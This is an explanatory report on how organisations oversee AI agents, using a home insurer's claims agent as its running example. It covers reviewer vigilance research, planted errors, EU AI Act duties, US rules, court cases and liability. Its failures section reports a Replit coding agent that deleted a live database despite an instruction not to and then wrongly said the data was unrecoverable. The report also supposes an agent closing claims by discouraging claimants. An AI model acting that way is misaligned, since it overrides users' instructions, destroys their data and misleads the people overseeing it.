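The clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the rest of the contract, so a benefits office that attached them would still have to write its own rule about the 300 test applications. A small town council may also struggle to impose them on a large American developer. Because the clauses are voluntary, a developer can decline them and wait for a buyer that doesn't require them.

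### What large private buyers ask for

Private buyers can use similar wording. The *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) from SCL, a professional society for technology law, cover duties including risk management, data governance, record keeping and human oversight. But each company chooses which of these duties to require, and it usually starts with threats to its own business, such as leaked data, service failures and sudden price rises.

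The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to include certain terms in their contracts with technology suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, these include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and an exit period long enough to switch to another one. A large bank can therefore tell a developer that the law requires these terms, which puts it in a strong negotiating position.

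Banks have also obtained changes without a legal requirement. Some of the largest American banks helped design Anthropic's new data safeguards. Like the federal government, they wanted confidentiality, but they had reason to support monitoring rather than remove it because credentials could be stolen.

A home insurer with the same bargaining power might negotiate excellent terms on security, audits and exit without asking how often the claims agent wrongly refuses a valid claim. Policyholders have no part in the negotiation. An insurance regulator could require the insurer to test for wrongful refusals before accepting the agent. The insurer would need the supplier's help to run the test, and the supplier could spread the cost over all the insurers it serves.

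## What safe use asks of the customer, and why checks weaken

A contract can give an organisation the right to test an AI system, read its logs and switch it off, but the organisation's own staff have to do these things. The home insurer's supplier might promise a record of every step the claims agent takes, but the record is useful only if someone at the insurer reads it. Organisations often depend most on human review, which tends to weaken as AI improves because people who rarely find mistakes have less reason to keep looking for them.

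### What only the customer can do

The insurer can test the agent on its own claims before relying on it. For a month, the agent could propose a decision on every claim without sending or paying anything, while handlers decided the same claims without seeing its proposals. The insurer should then compare the two sets of decisions by type of claim, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If slow leaks make up a tenth of claims, and the agent gets 11% of them wrong and 1% of everything else, its overall error rate is only 2%.

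Permissions are more reliable than instructions. A model may fail to follow an instruction never to pay more than £2,000, but a payment system with a £2,000 limit will decline any larger transfer whatever the model does. Limiting access protects data in the same way. An agent with read-only access to policy records can't delete them, and an agent with no access to medical files can't leak their contents.

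The insurer also has to decide which actions need a person's approval. It helps to consider how hard an action is to undo and who suffers if it is wrong. A request for a missing invoice does little damage, so the agent can send it without approval. A refusal is harder to undo because most people never appeal. Requiring approval for everything is a mistake, since a handler who has just approved forty harmless requests will probably approve the next one without reading it.

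Logs should cover the reviewers as well as the agent, recording which documents each handler opened, what she changed and how long she took. A handler who approves 300 refusals in an hour has spent an average of twelve seconds on each. She may need more time or fewer cases rather than a reprimand. Training can help if it includes real mistakes the agent has made, but handlers also need the authority to overrule the agent.

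An appeal works best if the person deciding it looks at the claim before reading the agent's reasons. The insurer can use the results of appeals to find faults in the agent. If appeals about slow leaks succeed three times as often as others, the insurer should retest the agent on slow leaks and reopen old refusals of those claims, including the ones that weren't appealed.

Finally, the insurer needs to be able to hand the work back to people. Eight handlers used to settle its 40,000 claims a year, or about 770 a week. If it keeps only two, they can settle about 190 a week, and switching the agent off for a fortnight would leave a backlog of more than 1,100 claims. That gives a manager a strong reason to keep the agent running despite doubts about it. Keeping more staff costs money every month but helps only when something goes wrong.

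### Why reviewers check less as AI improves

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, described the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. As AI makes fewer mistakes, an organisation has to pay more to keep people looking for them, according to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary of their research.

A simple version shows why. Suppose the insurer can't see how carefully a handler checks each claim, so it pays her a bonus whenever the final decision is correct. Checking costs her £1 of effort. If she checks, she catches half of the agent's errors, and if she doesn't, she catches none. Her effort changes the result only when the agent has made an error and she notices it, so the bonus must be at least:

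*cost of effort / (AI error rate × gain in detection)*

| AI error rate | Chance that checking changes the result | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | £20 |
| 1% | 0.5% | £200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | £2,000 |

The insurer would have to pay this bonus on nearly every claim, because nearly every decision is correct anyway. At a 1% error rate, a careful handler earns £200 on 99.5% of claims. The insurer pays an average of £199 a claim and prevents one error in every 200 claims, so each prevented error costs almost £40,000. If the insurer could see her effort and pay for it directly, each prevented error would cost £200.

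A fine would be cheaper. If the handler lost £200 for each error she missed, she would have the same reason to check, and a careful handler would lose only £1 a claim on average. Few employees would accept such a contract, though the threat of dismissal or professional discipline works a little like a fine. The calculation leaves out people who check because they care about the claimant. But according to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

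Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the same problem affects any scheme that pays only according to whether the final output is correct, including random spot checks and comparisons between reviewers. When pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, the cost of sustaining effort grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. For more complicated schemes, they prove only that the cost must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of that ratio. For a risk-neutral reviewer, cutting the error rate from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the first lower limit by 100 but the second by only three. A better-designed bonus might therefore reduce the problem considerably, but no bonus of this kind can remove it.

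Checking less is sometimes sensible. If an error does £200 of harm and a £1 check catches half of all errors, society gains from the check only while the agent errs in more than 1% of cases. But an insurer that pays for the check and bears a quarter of the harm gains only while the error rate is above 4%. Once the rate falls below 4%, the insurer saves money by dropping the check, even though society would benefit from keeping it until the rate reaches 1%.

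According to Wharton's summary, managers may respond by delaying AI, by letting it work alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The summary recommends systems that are predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know which work to check. An online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) supports this. Participants gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, yet put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing. For the insurer, this policy works only if the agent is rarely confident and wrong, which is another reason to test it by type of claim.

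### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose that the organisation make the AI give deliberately wrong answers on a small share of tasks, and pay a bonus to reviewers who correct them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, not on how many the AI makes on its own.

Suppose the insurer plants errors in 5% of claims. A handler who checks will find half of them, so a bonus of £40 for each planted error she finds covers her effort (5% × 0.5 × £40 = £1). The insurer pays an average of £1 a claim, whether the agent errs in 10% of real cases or 0.1%. A bonus for correct decisions would cost far more, at £199, because even a handler who never checks would receive it 99% of the time. She would earn nothing from a bonus for finding planted errors.

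Planted errors also measure how well people check. If the handlers catch 1,000 of 2,000 planted errors in a year and also correct 200 real ones, the insurer can estimate that the agent made about 400 real errors and that 200 got through. Without the planted errors, it would know only about the 200 corrections and might conclude from the low number that the agent was excellent.

Airports already do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of harmless bags. For office work, Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answer or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Reused mistakes look more natural, but an organisation needs a stock of them. It also has to make sure a planted refusal never reaches a real claimant.

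The scheme has a gap that matters for decisions with only two possible answers. In the model, a reviewer misses or corrects errors but never changes a correct answer to a wrong one. But a handler could collect every bonus by reversing every refusal. The insurer would have to penalise unnecessary reversals too, which would require knowing the right answer to some ordinary claims.

Yin and colleagues also did not test the scheme with real reviewers. They used existing data about a post-election survey and proteins, with assumed formulas for how effort affects cost and accuracy. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. These results are evidence that the mathematics works when people respond to incentives as assumed.

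### How people behave when they check AI

People may not respond that way. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 American participants to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers created the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether participants had to correct the errors they flagged, whether they could earn a bonus for good performance, and whether the first three of ten suggestions were right or wrong.

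Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect, which is a reason to doubt that pay alone will fix weak review. It doesn't refute the contracting paradox, though, because a larger bonus might have worked. Attitudes mattered more, and people sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked automation.

Claims software can easily have the same flaw as the experiment's harder condition. If approving a refusal takes one click but overturning it requires a written justification, the handler has a reason to approve. The insurer could ask for a short reason in both cases, or let the handler pass a doubtful refusal to a colleague. Either change would probably cost less than the bonuses in the contracting model.

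An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong machine advice, among recruiters assessing job applicants. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes how recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed more alert and improved with practice. This is the closest experimental match to the paradox, because the quality of the AI changed how hard people worked.

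Training doesn't seem to protect people fully. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in using AI diagnosed six invented patients. All could consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), and about 70% did. The researchers randomly assigned each physician either error-free advice or advice with serious mistakes inserted, and those given the flawed advice did significantly worse. GPT-4o is old, but a better model would not have changed the test much because the researchers inserted the mistakes. In practice, a better model would make such mistakes less often, which on Dell'Acqua's evidence might make doctors less likely to notice them.

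*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found the bias in only about 7% of cases. The pathologists were often reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, even when the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though the sample may have been too small to detect an increase, and it seemed to make the errors more severe. An insurer could similarly have handlers record a view on difficult claims before they see the agent's proposal. That would slow them down and sometimes lead them to reject good advice, so it makes most sense for refusals.

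Evidence from ordinary medical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports on a trial in which a chatbot helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. A program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. But the researchers didn't plant mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about whether the doctors would have caught them.

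These results differ partly because the work differs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A pathologist who examines a slide and forms her own opinion is much better placed to catch the AI's mistakes than a claims handler who opens a queue of 200 proposed refusals. An error rate from one workplace is therefore a poor guide to another, and the insurer has to measure its own.

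### Review at a company that doubled its output

Reviewers can also run out of time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within twelve months. The company would measure output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

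Developers almost exactly met the target. In April 2026, the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He and his colleagues attribute a smaller increase, of roughly 1.5 times, to the developers' own use of AI, though they are more confident that AI use caused an increase than they are about its size. The pull requests also became larger, so developers did not meet the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

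| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review grew much faster than their share of the total. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 by April 2026, and the number without human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99. Reviewers had not given up, since they commented on about 65 pull requests, up from 39. But each reviewer was handling twice as many as before, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment.

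He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Many of the old human reviews may have caught little, and automated reviewers may have done that part of the job well enough. Or the damage may take longer to appear. These measures miss security holes, service failures and code that nobody at the company understands any more, and He and colleagues accept that they can't rule these out.

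The company was an unusually favourable place to try this, because it had no limits on spending for AI tools and a lot of new code. Its experience is still a useful warning to the insurer, because management set a target for output but none for review. Software developers also have automated tests that can expose many faults within minutes. A claims department has no check that quick, so the same loss of human review would probably do more harm there.

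### When checking costs more than the work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this imbalance to spread through the economy. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, but people's time and experience limit how cheaply they can check the results. The paper divides work into four zones based on these two costs. The insurance examples here are invented.

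| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe Industrial": comparing an invoice with a price list | "Runaway Risk": letting an agent revise the rules for thousands of claims over a year |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human Artisan": repairing a damp wall | "Pure Tacit": judging whether a grieving claimant needs more time |

In the runaway-risk zone, a firm can profit from using AI that nobody has checked, because other people bear much of the harm when the output meets a measurable target but not the purpose behind it. For example, an AI agent might close claims quickly by discouraging people from pursuing them.

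Catalini and colleagues also argue that automation reduces the future supply of people who can check its work. People learn to judge difficult claims by handling easy ones, so an insurer that automates all the easy claims stops training the people it will need to supervise the agent. Meanwhile, experienced staff turn what they know into data that helps train their replacements. The loss of training is plausible for claims handling, and an insurer could counter it by reserving some easy claims for trainees, even though the agent could settle them for less.

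The paper is theoretical, and its central claim, that the gap between automation and checking keeps widening, depends heavily on how people check. Some answers take a lot of work to produce but little to verify. A program can confirm in a fraction of a second that a payment matches the policy limit, however long the agent spent processing the claim. Organisations can check more of an agent's work by asking for output in a form that people can verify quickly, such as a refusal that quotes the exact policy clause and links to the photograph it relies on.

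Customers can also use a second AI system to check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because both systems may miss the same things. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts with planted mistakes. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking a whole draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile once more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 of 600 minutes). The reviewer checked more when the researchers told it errors were more common. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the mistake.

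An AI reviewer may therefore also check less when it expects few errors, but its operator can fix that much more easily than with a person, by instructing it to check every line. The experiment used errors that a lookup could expose, which are the easiest kind to catch. More lookups would not help if the claims agent and its AI reviewer both misunderstood what counts as slow wear.

### Two failures and the checks that were missing

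In 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The employment department had paid about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also included an invented quotation from a court judgment in the Robodebt affair. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that its staff had used a GPT-4o system for part of the work. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

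Deloitte didn't publicly confirm that the AI had invented the references, but language models are well known for this error. No one had checked the references by opening each source. For a report with 150 references, that would take about twelve hours at five minutes each, which is very little in a project of this size. Deloitte should have done it before delivery, and the department could have checked a sample before accepting the work. A sample of ten or twenty might well have revealed a false reference. The organisations didn't do enough checking even though it was easy, so the contracting paradox and the effort of verification explain only part of the problem.

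The other failure involved an AI coding agent from the company Replit, which the software investor Jason Lemkin was using to build an application in July 2025. He told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he was able to restore it.

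The model ran a destructive command against instructions and gave wrong information about the recovery. No safeguard separated the agent from the live data. Lemkin's instruction was clear, but it was only text, and the agent could still delete the records. A separate development copy would have made the same mistake harmless. Replit is partly responsible for the lack of one, because it sold the product to people without much technical training. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. A large company with its own engineers would have less excuse for relying on the supplier's default.

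In both cases, someone noticed the damage fairly quickly, because one mistake was in a public report and the other emptied a database. But a wrongly refused insurance claim looks the same in the insurer's records as a correctly refused one. Well-known incidents are therefore a poor sample of what goes wrong, and probably overrepresent mistakes that embarrass or harm the organisation.

### Which safeguards organisations have

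Surveys suggest that formal responsibility for AI is more common than a good understanding of it. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 84% of respondents had a person accountable for their approach to AI, but only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it. The regulators linked this partial understanding to the use of models from other companies. Similarly, an accountable executive at the insurer might be able to explain the approval process without knowing which claims the agent gets wrong.

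Organisations also tend to overrate their own practices. In an index that Australia's National AI Centre commissioned in 2024, 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but the researchers judged them right in only 29% of cases. That result depends on which practices the researchers counted, but it is still a good reason to prefer surveys that ask about specific safeguards over those that ask managers whether they are careful.

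Human review varies widely. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that staff reviewed all of its output before use, while a similar share said that staff reviewed a fifth of it or less. Neither figure measures how safe the organisations were, because checking everything would be wasteful for first drafts of advertisements and far too little for benefit refusals if reviewers only clicked to approve. The gaps in American federal agencies' records, and the many small firms without any AI policy, also suggest that organisations often start using AI before deciding how to supervise it.

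All three surveys predate the wide use of agents, and they rely on what organisations say about themselves. The records from one company in He and colleagues' study are more informative because they show how many changes a person reviewed and how many drew a comment. An insurer could similarly publish what share of its agent's refusals handlers opened, what share they changed and what share were overturned on appeal. If handlers changed only 1% of refusals, the agent might be very accurate or the handlers might have stopped reading. To find out which, the insurer would need to plant errors and see whether handlers caught them.

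## Who is legally responsible and who pays for harm

An insurer is still responsible for wrongly refused claims if its claims handlers approved the refusals without reading them, and it normally can't defend itself by blaming its software. Whether it can recover its loss from the software's supplier depends on their contract. Some laws also impose duties on buyers of AI systems before anyone has been harmed.

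### What the EU requires of customers

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so it applies to a British insurer that uses AI to settle claims in Ireland. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how an amending law changed the Act in July 2026.

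The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. An annex to the Act lists many of them, including deciding who gets public benefits, judging people's creditworthiness, and assessing risks and setting prices for life and health insurance. An agent that decides applications at a European benefits office is therefore high-risk. The home insurer's agent probably isn't, because the annex doesn't list home insurance claims, even though a wrongful refusal could cost a family thousands of euros.

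| Duty | Home insurer's agent | Benefits office's agent | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's understanding of AI (Article 4) | Yes | Yes | February 2025 |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Yes, through the supplier | Yes, through the supplier | August 2026 |
| Oversee and monitor the system, keep logs (Article 26) | Probably not | Yes | December 2027 |
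| Tell people that AI helps decide their case (Article 26) | Probably not | Yes | December 2027 |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Probably not | Yes | December 2027 |

The amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they have to support its development, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An office could probably comply by offering a suitable course, even if some caseworkers still couldn't recognise the agent's mistakes. Article 26 does require the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent, but it won't apply until the end of 2027.

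Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. The software firm that sells the claims agent would have to build this in, so a policyholder who exchanged emails with the agent would learn that it was a machine. But if the agent decided the claim and a handler sent the letter, Article 50 wouldn't require the letter to mention AI. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text published to inform the public, but a refusal letter is neither. Anthropic's usage policy does require its customers to tell the policyholder that AI helped make the decision, but she would find it hard to enforce a contract between two companies.

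Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, partly fills the gap by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where it allows an insurer to automate such a decision, the claimant can generally demand that a person review the case. The home insurer would therefore still need a working appeals process.

### What high-risk users must do

Under Article 26, the benefits office must use the agent according to the provider's instructions and assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. If the office controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also tell applicants that it uses AI to help decide their cases, and must not use a system missing from the EU's register. An employer that introduces a high-risk system at work must first tell the affected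 staff and their representatives.

The office must also monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must tell the supplier and the regulator and suspend the agent's use. It must immediately report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against applicants could therefore count even if nobody was physically hurt.

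The office must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That is short for decisions people may challenge much later, because an applicant who discovers a mistake after eight months may find that the relevant logs have been deleted.

Banks and insurers satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This saves them from reporting the same work twice, but a supervisor concerned mainly with an insurer's finances might ask less about individual decisions.

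Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's impact before they first use it. These are public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then send the results to the regulator.

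The Omnibus lets organisations refer to, or reuse parts of, the assessment they already make under data protection law. This is a sensible way to reduce paperwork, provided they reuse only the parts that address the same questions. A data protection assessment might establish that the office stores payslips securely without covering what happens to a family whose benefits the agent wrongly refuses.

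A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The money goes to the state, so the people harmed have to seek compensation under other laws.

### When a customer takes on the provider's duties

A customer can become a provider without writing any software. Under Article 25, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. (In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.)

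The third route matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose an insurer buys an AI system to summarise documents, and its life insurance team starts using it to set individual customers' premiums. The insurer could become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties such as technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A team could trigger these duties almost by accident, especially if the AI came with software it already had.

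The original supplier stops being the provider of that system but normally has to help the new provider. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, this includes giving the new provider enough technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The supplier doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

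The exception is fair to a supplier whose customer ignores its terms. But one sentence in those terms can also leave the customer with a provider's duties and without the information needed to carry them out. An insurer should therefore read the supplier's terms before using an existing tool for a new task.

### What American states require

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, and the states have tended to regulate the use of AI in particular decisions. Colorado tried a broader approach with a 2024 law that required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, including those about insurance, jobs and housing. Deployers would have to assess the effects of their systems, tell people about unfavourable decisions and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human.

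In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its 2024 AI law from February to 30 June 2026, and businesses kept pressing for narrower duties. The 2024 text is therefore an unreliable guide to what a company operating in Colorado must do now.

In September 2026, California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire people. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill on automated workplace decisions in October 2025. The state already had a similar rule for health insurers. Since January 2025, it has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI system, to make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

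These bans are easier to understand than a general duty of care, but their effect depends on what counts as a human decision. Employees get very little protection if a manager can approve a list of dismissals without opening the files.

Neither Californian rule covers the home insurer's claims agent, which is more likely to fall under state insurance regulators. In more than twenty states, regulators have adopted a model bulletin, first issued in 2023, to remind insurers that their decisions must comply with insurance law even when AI makes or supports them. These regulators also expect insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, including systems bought from other companies.

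### Companies and their suppliers in court

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay him because its policy didn't allow claims after travel.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known which part of the website to trust. It awarded him about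 C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision came from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also answered Moffatt before ChatGPT was released, so it probably didn't use a modern language model. But the tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. If the insurer's agent told a policyholder that her policy covered slow leaks, and she paid a plumber because of that, she could make a similar argument.

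In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of recruitment software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says more than 100 employers rejected him after he applied through Workday's software. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims against Workday to continue. American employment discrimination law can cover an employer's agents, meaning those who act on its behalf, as well as the employer itself. Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring decisions to Workday, because its software allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others rather than just applying rules the employers had set. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which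 other applicants over 40 could join.

The two rulings established that a supplier may have to defend its product in court alongside, or instead of, the employers that use it. They did not decide whether the software discriminated. Workday can limit what it owes an employer by contract, but that contract doesn't bind job applicants, who never signed it.

Lin's reasoning relied on the wording of employment law, so a policyholder couldn't simply use it against the firm that supplied the claims agent. The policyholder would normally sue the insurer for the money it owed. A new EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation from software suppliers for products sold from 9 December 2026, but it covers injury, property damage and lost data, not purely financial losses such as a wrongly refused payment.

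### Caps, indemnities and insurance exclusions

After the insurer pays its policyholders, it may try to recover the cost from its AI supplier. Most contracts limit how much it can recover. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI suppliers capped their liability. Such caps are also common for ordinary software. A typical cap is the amount the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

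Suppose the insurer pays £100,000 a year for the claims agent, and a faulty update makes it wrongly refuse 1,000 claims. Reopening and compensating them costs £400 each, on top of the payments the insurer owed anyway, for a total of £400,000. With a cap of one year's fees, the insurer would bear at least £300,000 even if the supplier was entirely to blame. The cap also affects what the supplier does beforehand. If a £150,000 test would certainly have caught the fault, the test was worth running for the two companies together, but it would have saved the supplier only £100,000. (These figures are invented.)

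An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated cause. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer business customers protection against certain copyright claims. That helps a company sued over an AI-generated advertisement, but it doesn't cover an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim. A customer that breaks the usage policy may also have to cover the developer's losses, so an insurer that skipped required human review could pay for both companies' lawyers.

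There are good reasons to cap a developer's liability. A developer that charges a few pence per claim can't judge whether each customer uses the model for spelling corrections or for surgery, and unlimited liability for surgery would make spelling corrections much more expensive. The insurer also chose how many claims the agent could refuse before anyone checked.

An organisation's own liability insurance may not pay for harm caused by AI, because some insurers have started to exclude it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other kinds of business liability, including claims against directors. These documents are evidence that insurers are worried, but they don't show how many policies exclude AI,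 because insurers choose whether to use the wording.

Other insurers are selling cover for AI. Munich Re has covered some failures of AI performance since 2018, and specialist policies became available through Lloyd's of London in 2025. If such insurers based premiums on a system's test results, careful customers would pay less. But insurers need enough claims to learn which systems fail, and the technology changes quickly.

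### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

Economists often start from the idea that whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost should pay for the harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". If a £2,000 payment limit would have prevented a loss and only the insurer could have set it, the insurer should bear the loss. Making the developer pay would give the insurer less reason to set the limit.

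The test is harder to apply when both companies can reduce the same harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that wrongful refusals do £400,000 of harm a year and that someone has to pay for all of it. The developer could halve the harm by spending £60,000 on testing the model on claims documents. The insurer could also halve it by spending £50,000 on giving its handlers more time.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total |
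|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £0 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Developer only | £60,000 | £200,000 | £260,000 |
| Insurer only | £50,000 | £200,000 | £250,000 |
| Both | £110,000 | £100,000 | **£210,000** |

The insurer can cover the harm more cheaply than the developer can. But if the insurer pays for all of it, the developer has no reason to test, and the total cost stays at £250,000 instead of falling to £210,000.

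Splitting the cost of harm doesn't solve this. Once the insurer is careful, the developer's tests cost £60,000 and prevent another £100,000 of harm, so they are worth paying for only if the developer bears at least 60% of the harm. By the same reasoning, the insurer must bear at least 50%, so the shares would have to add up to at least 110%.

A rule based on fault can work better. If the developer had to pay for all the harm whenever it skipped reasonable tests, it would spend £60,000 on testing to avoid a bill of £200,000. The insurer would pay for any remaining harm, so it would give its handlers more time. But a court would have to determine which tests were reasonable, whether the developer had run them properly, and what caused each error. A claim may be wrongly refused because the model misread a photograph, an instruction defined "slow wear" badly, and the handler had only twelve seconds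 to look. Running the agent again may not reproduce the mistake.

The best way to divide responsibility also depends on how many customers the developer has. If the same £60,000 of tests would help thirty insurers, the cost is £2,000 each, and the developer can prevent that kind of error by far the most cheaply. An insurer is better placed to prevent mistakes caused by its own policy wording or by the number of cases it gives each handler. A good contract could therefore assign responsibility by type of fault rather than make one company liable for everything.

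### A weak rule for customers can reduce safety

Regulation can also change how two companies divide the work of making AI safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a second company that adapts it to a particular use. The second company could be an integrator, or an insurer that builds its own claims agent.

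In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to *x*, and the second company then raises it to *y*. Safer products earn more revenue, which the companies share. Each additional improvement costs more than the last. If they split revenue equally and all the other constants equal one, their profits are:

*developer: y/2 − x²*

*second company: y/2 − (y − x)²*

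Each company adds safety until a further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore adds 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires the second company to reach a safety level of at least 0.49. This rule lowers the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.49, because the developer now profits more by doing nothing and leaving the second company to meet the requirement alone. The developer's half of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.245, but it saves its whole cost of 0.0625. The second company still makes a tiny profit, so it complies rather than leave the market.

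The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules, with revenue still split equally.

| Minimum safety required | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 from the second company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 from the second company | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
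| 1 from the second company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the developer, 1 from the second company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the second company makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it does not change what it does. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety, but the developer still leaves most of the work to the second company. Once the minimum is high enough, the developer also takes all of the profit.

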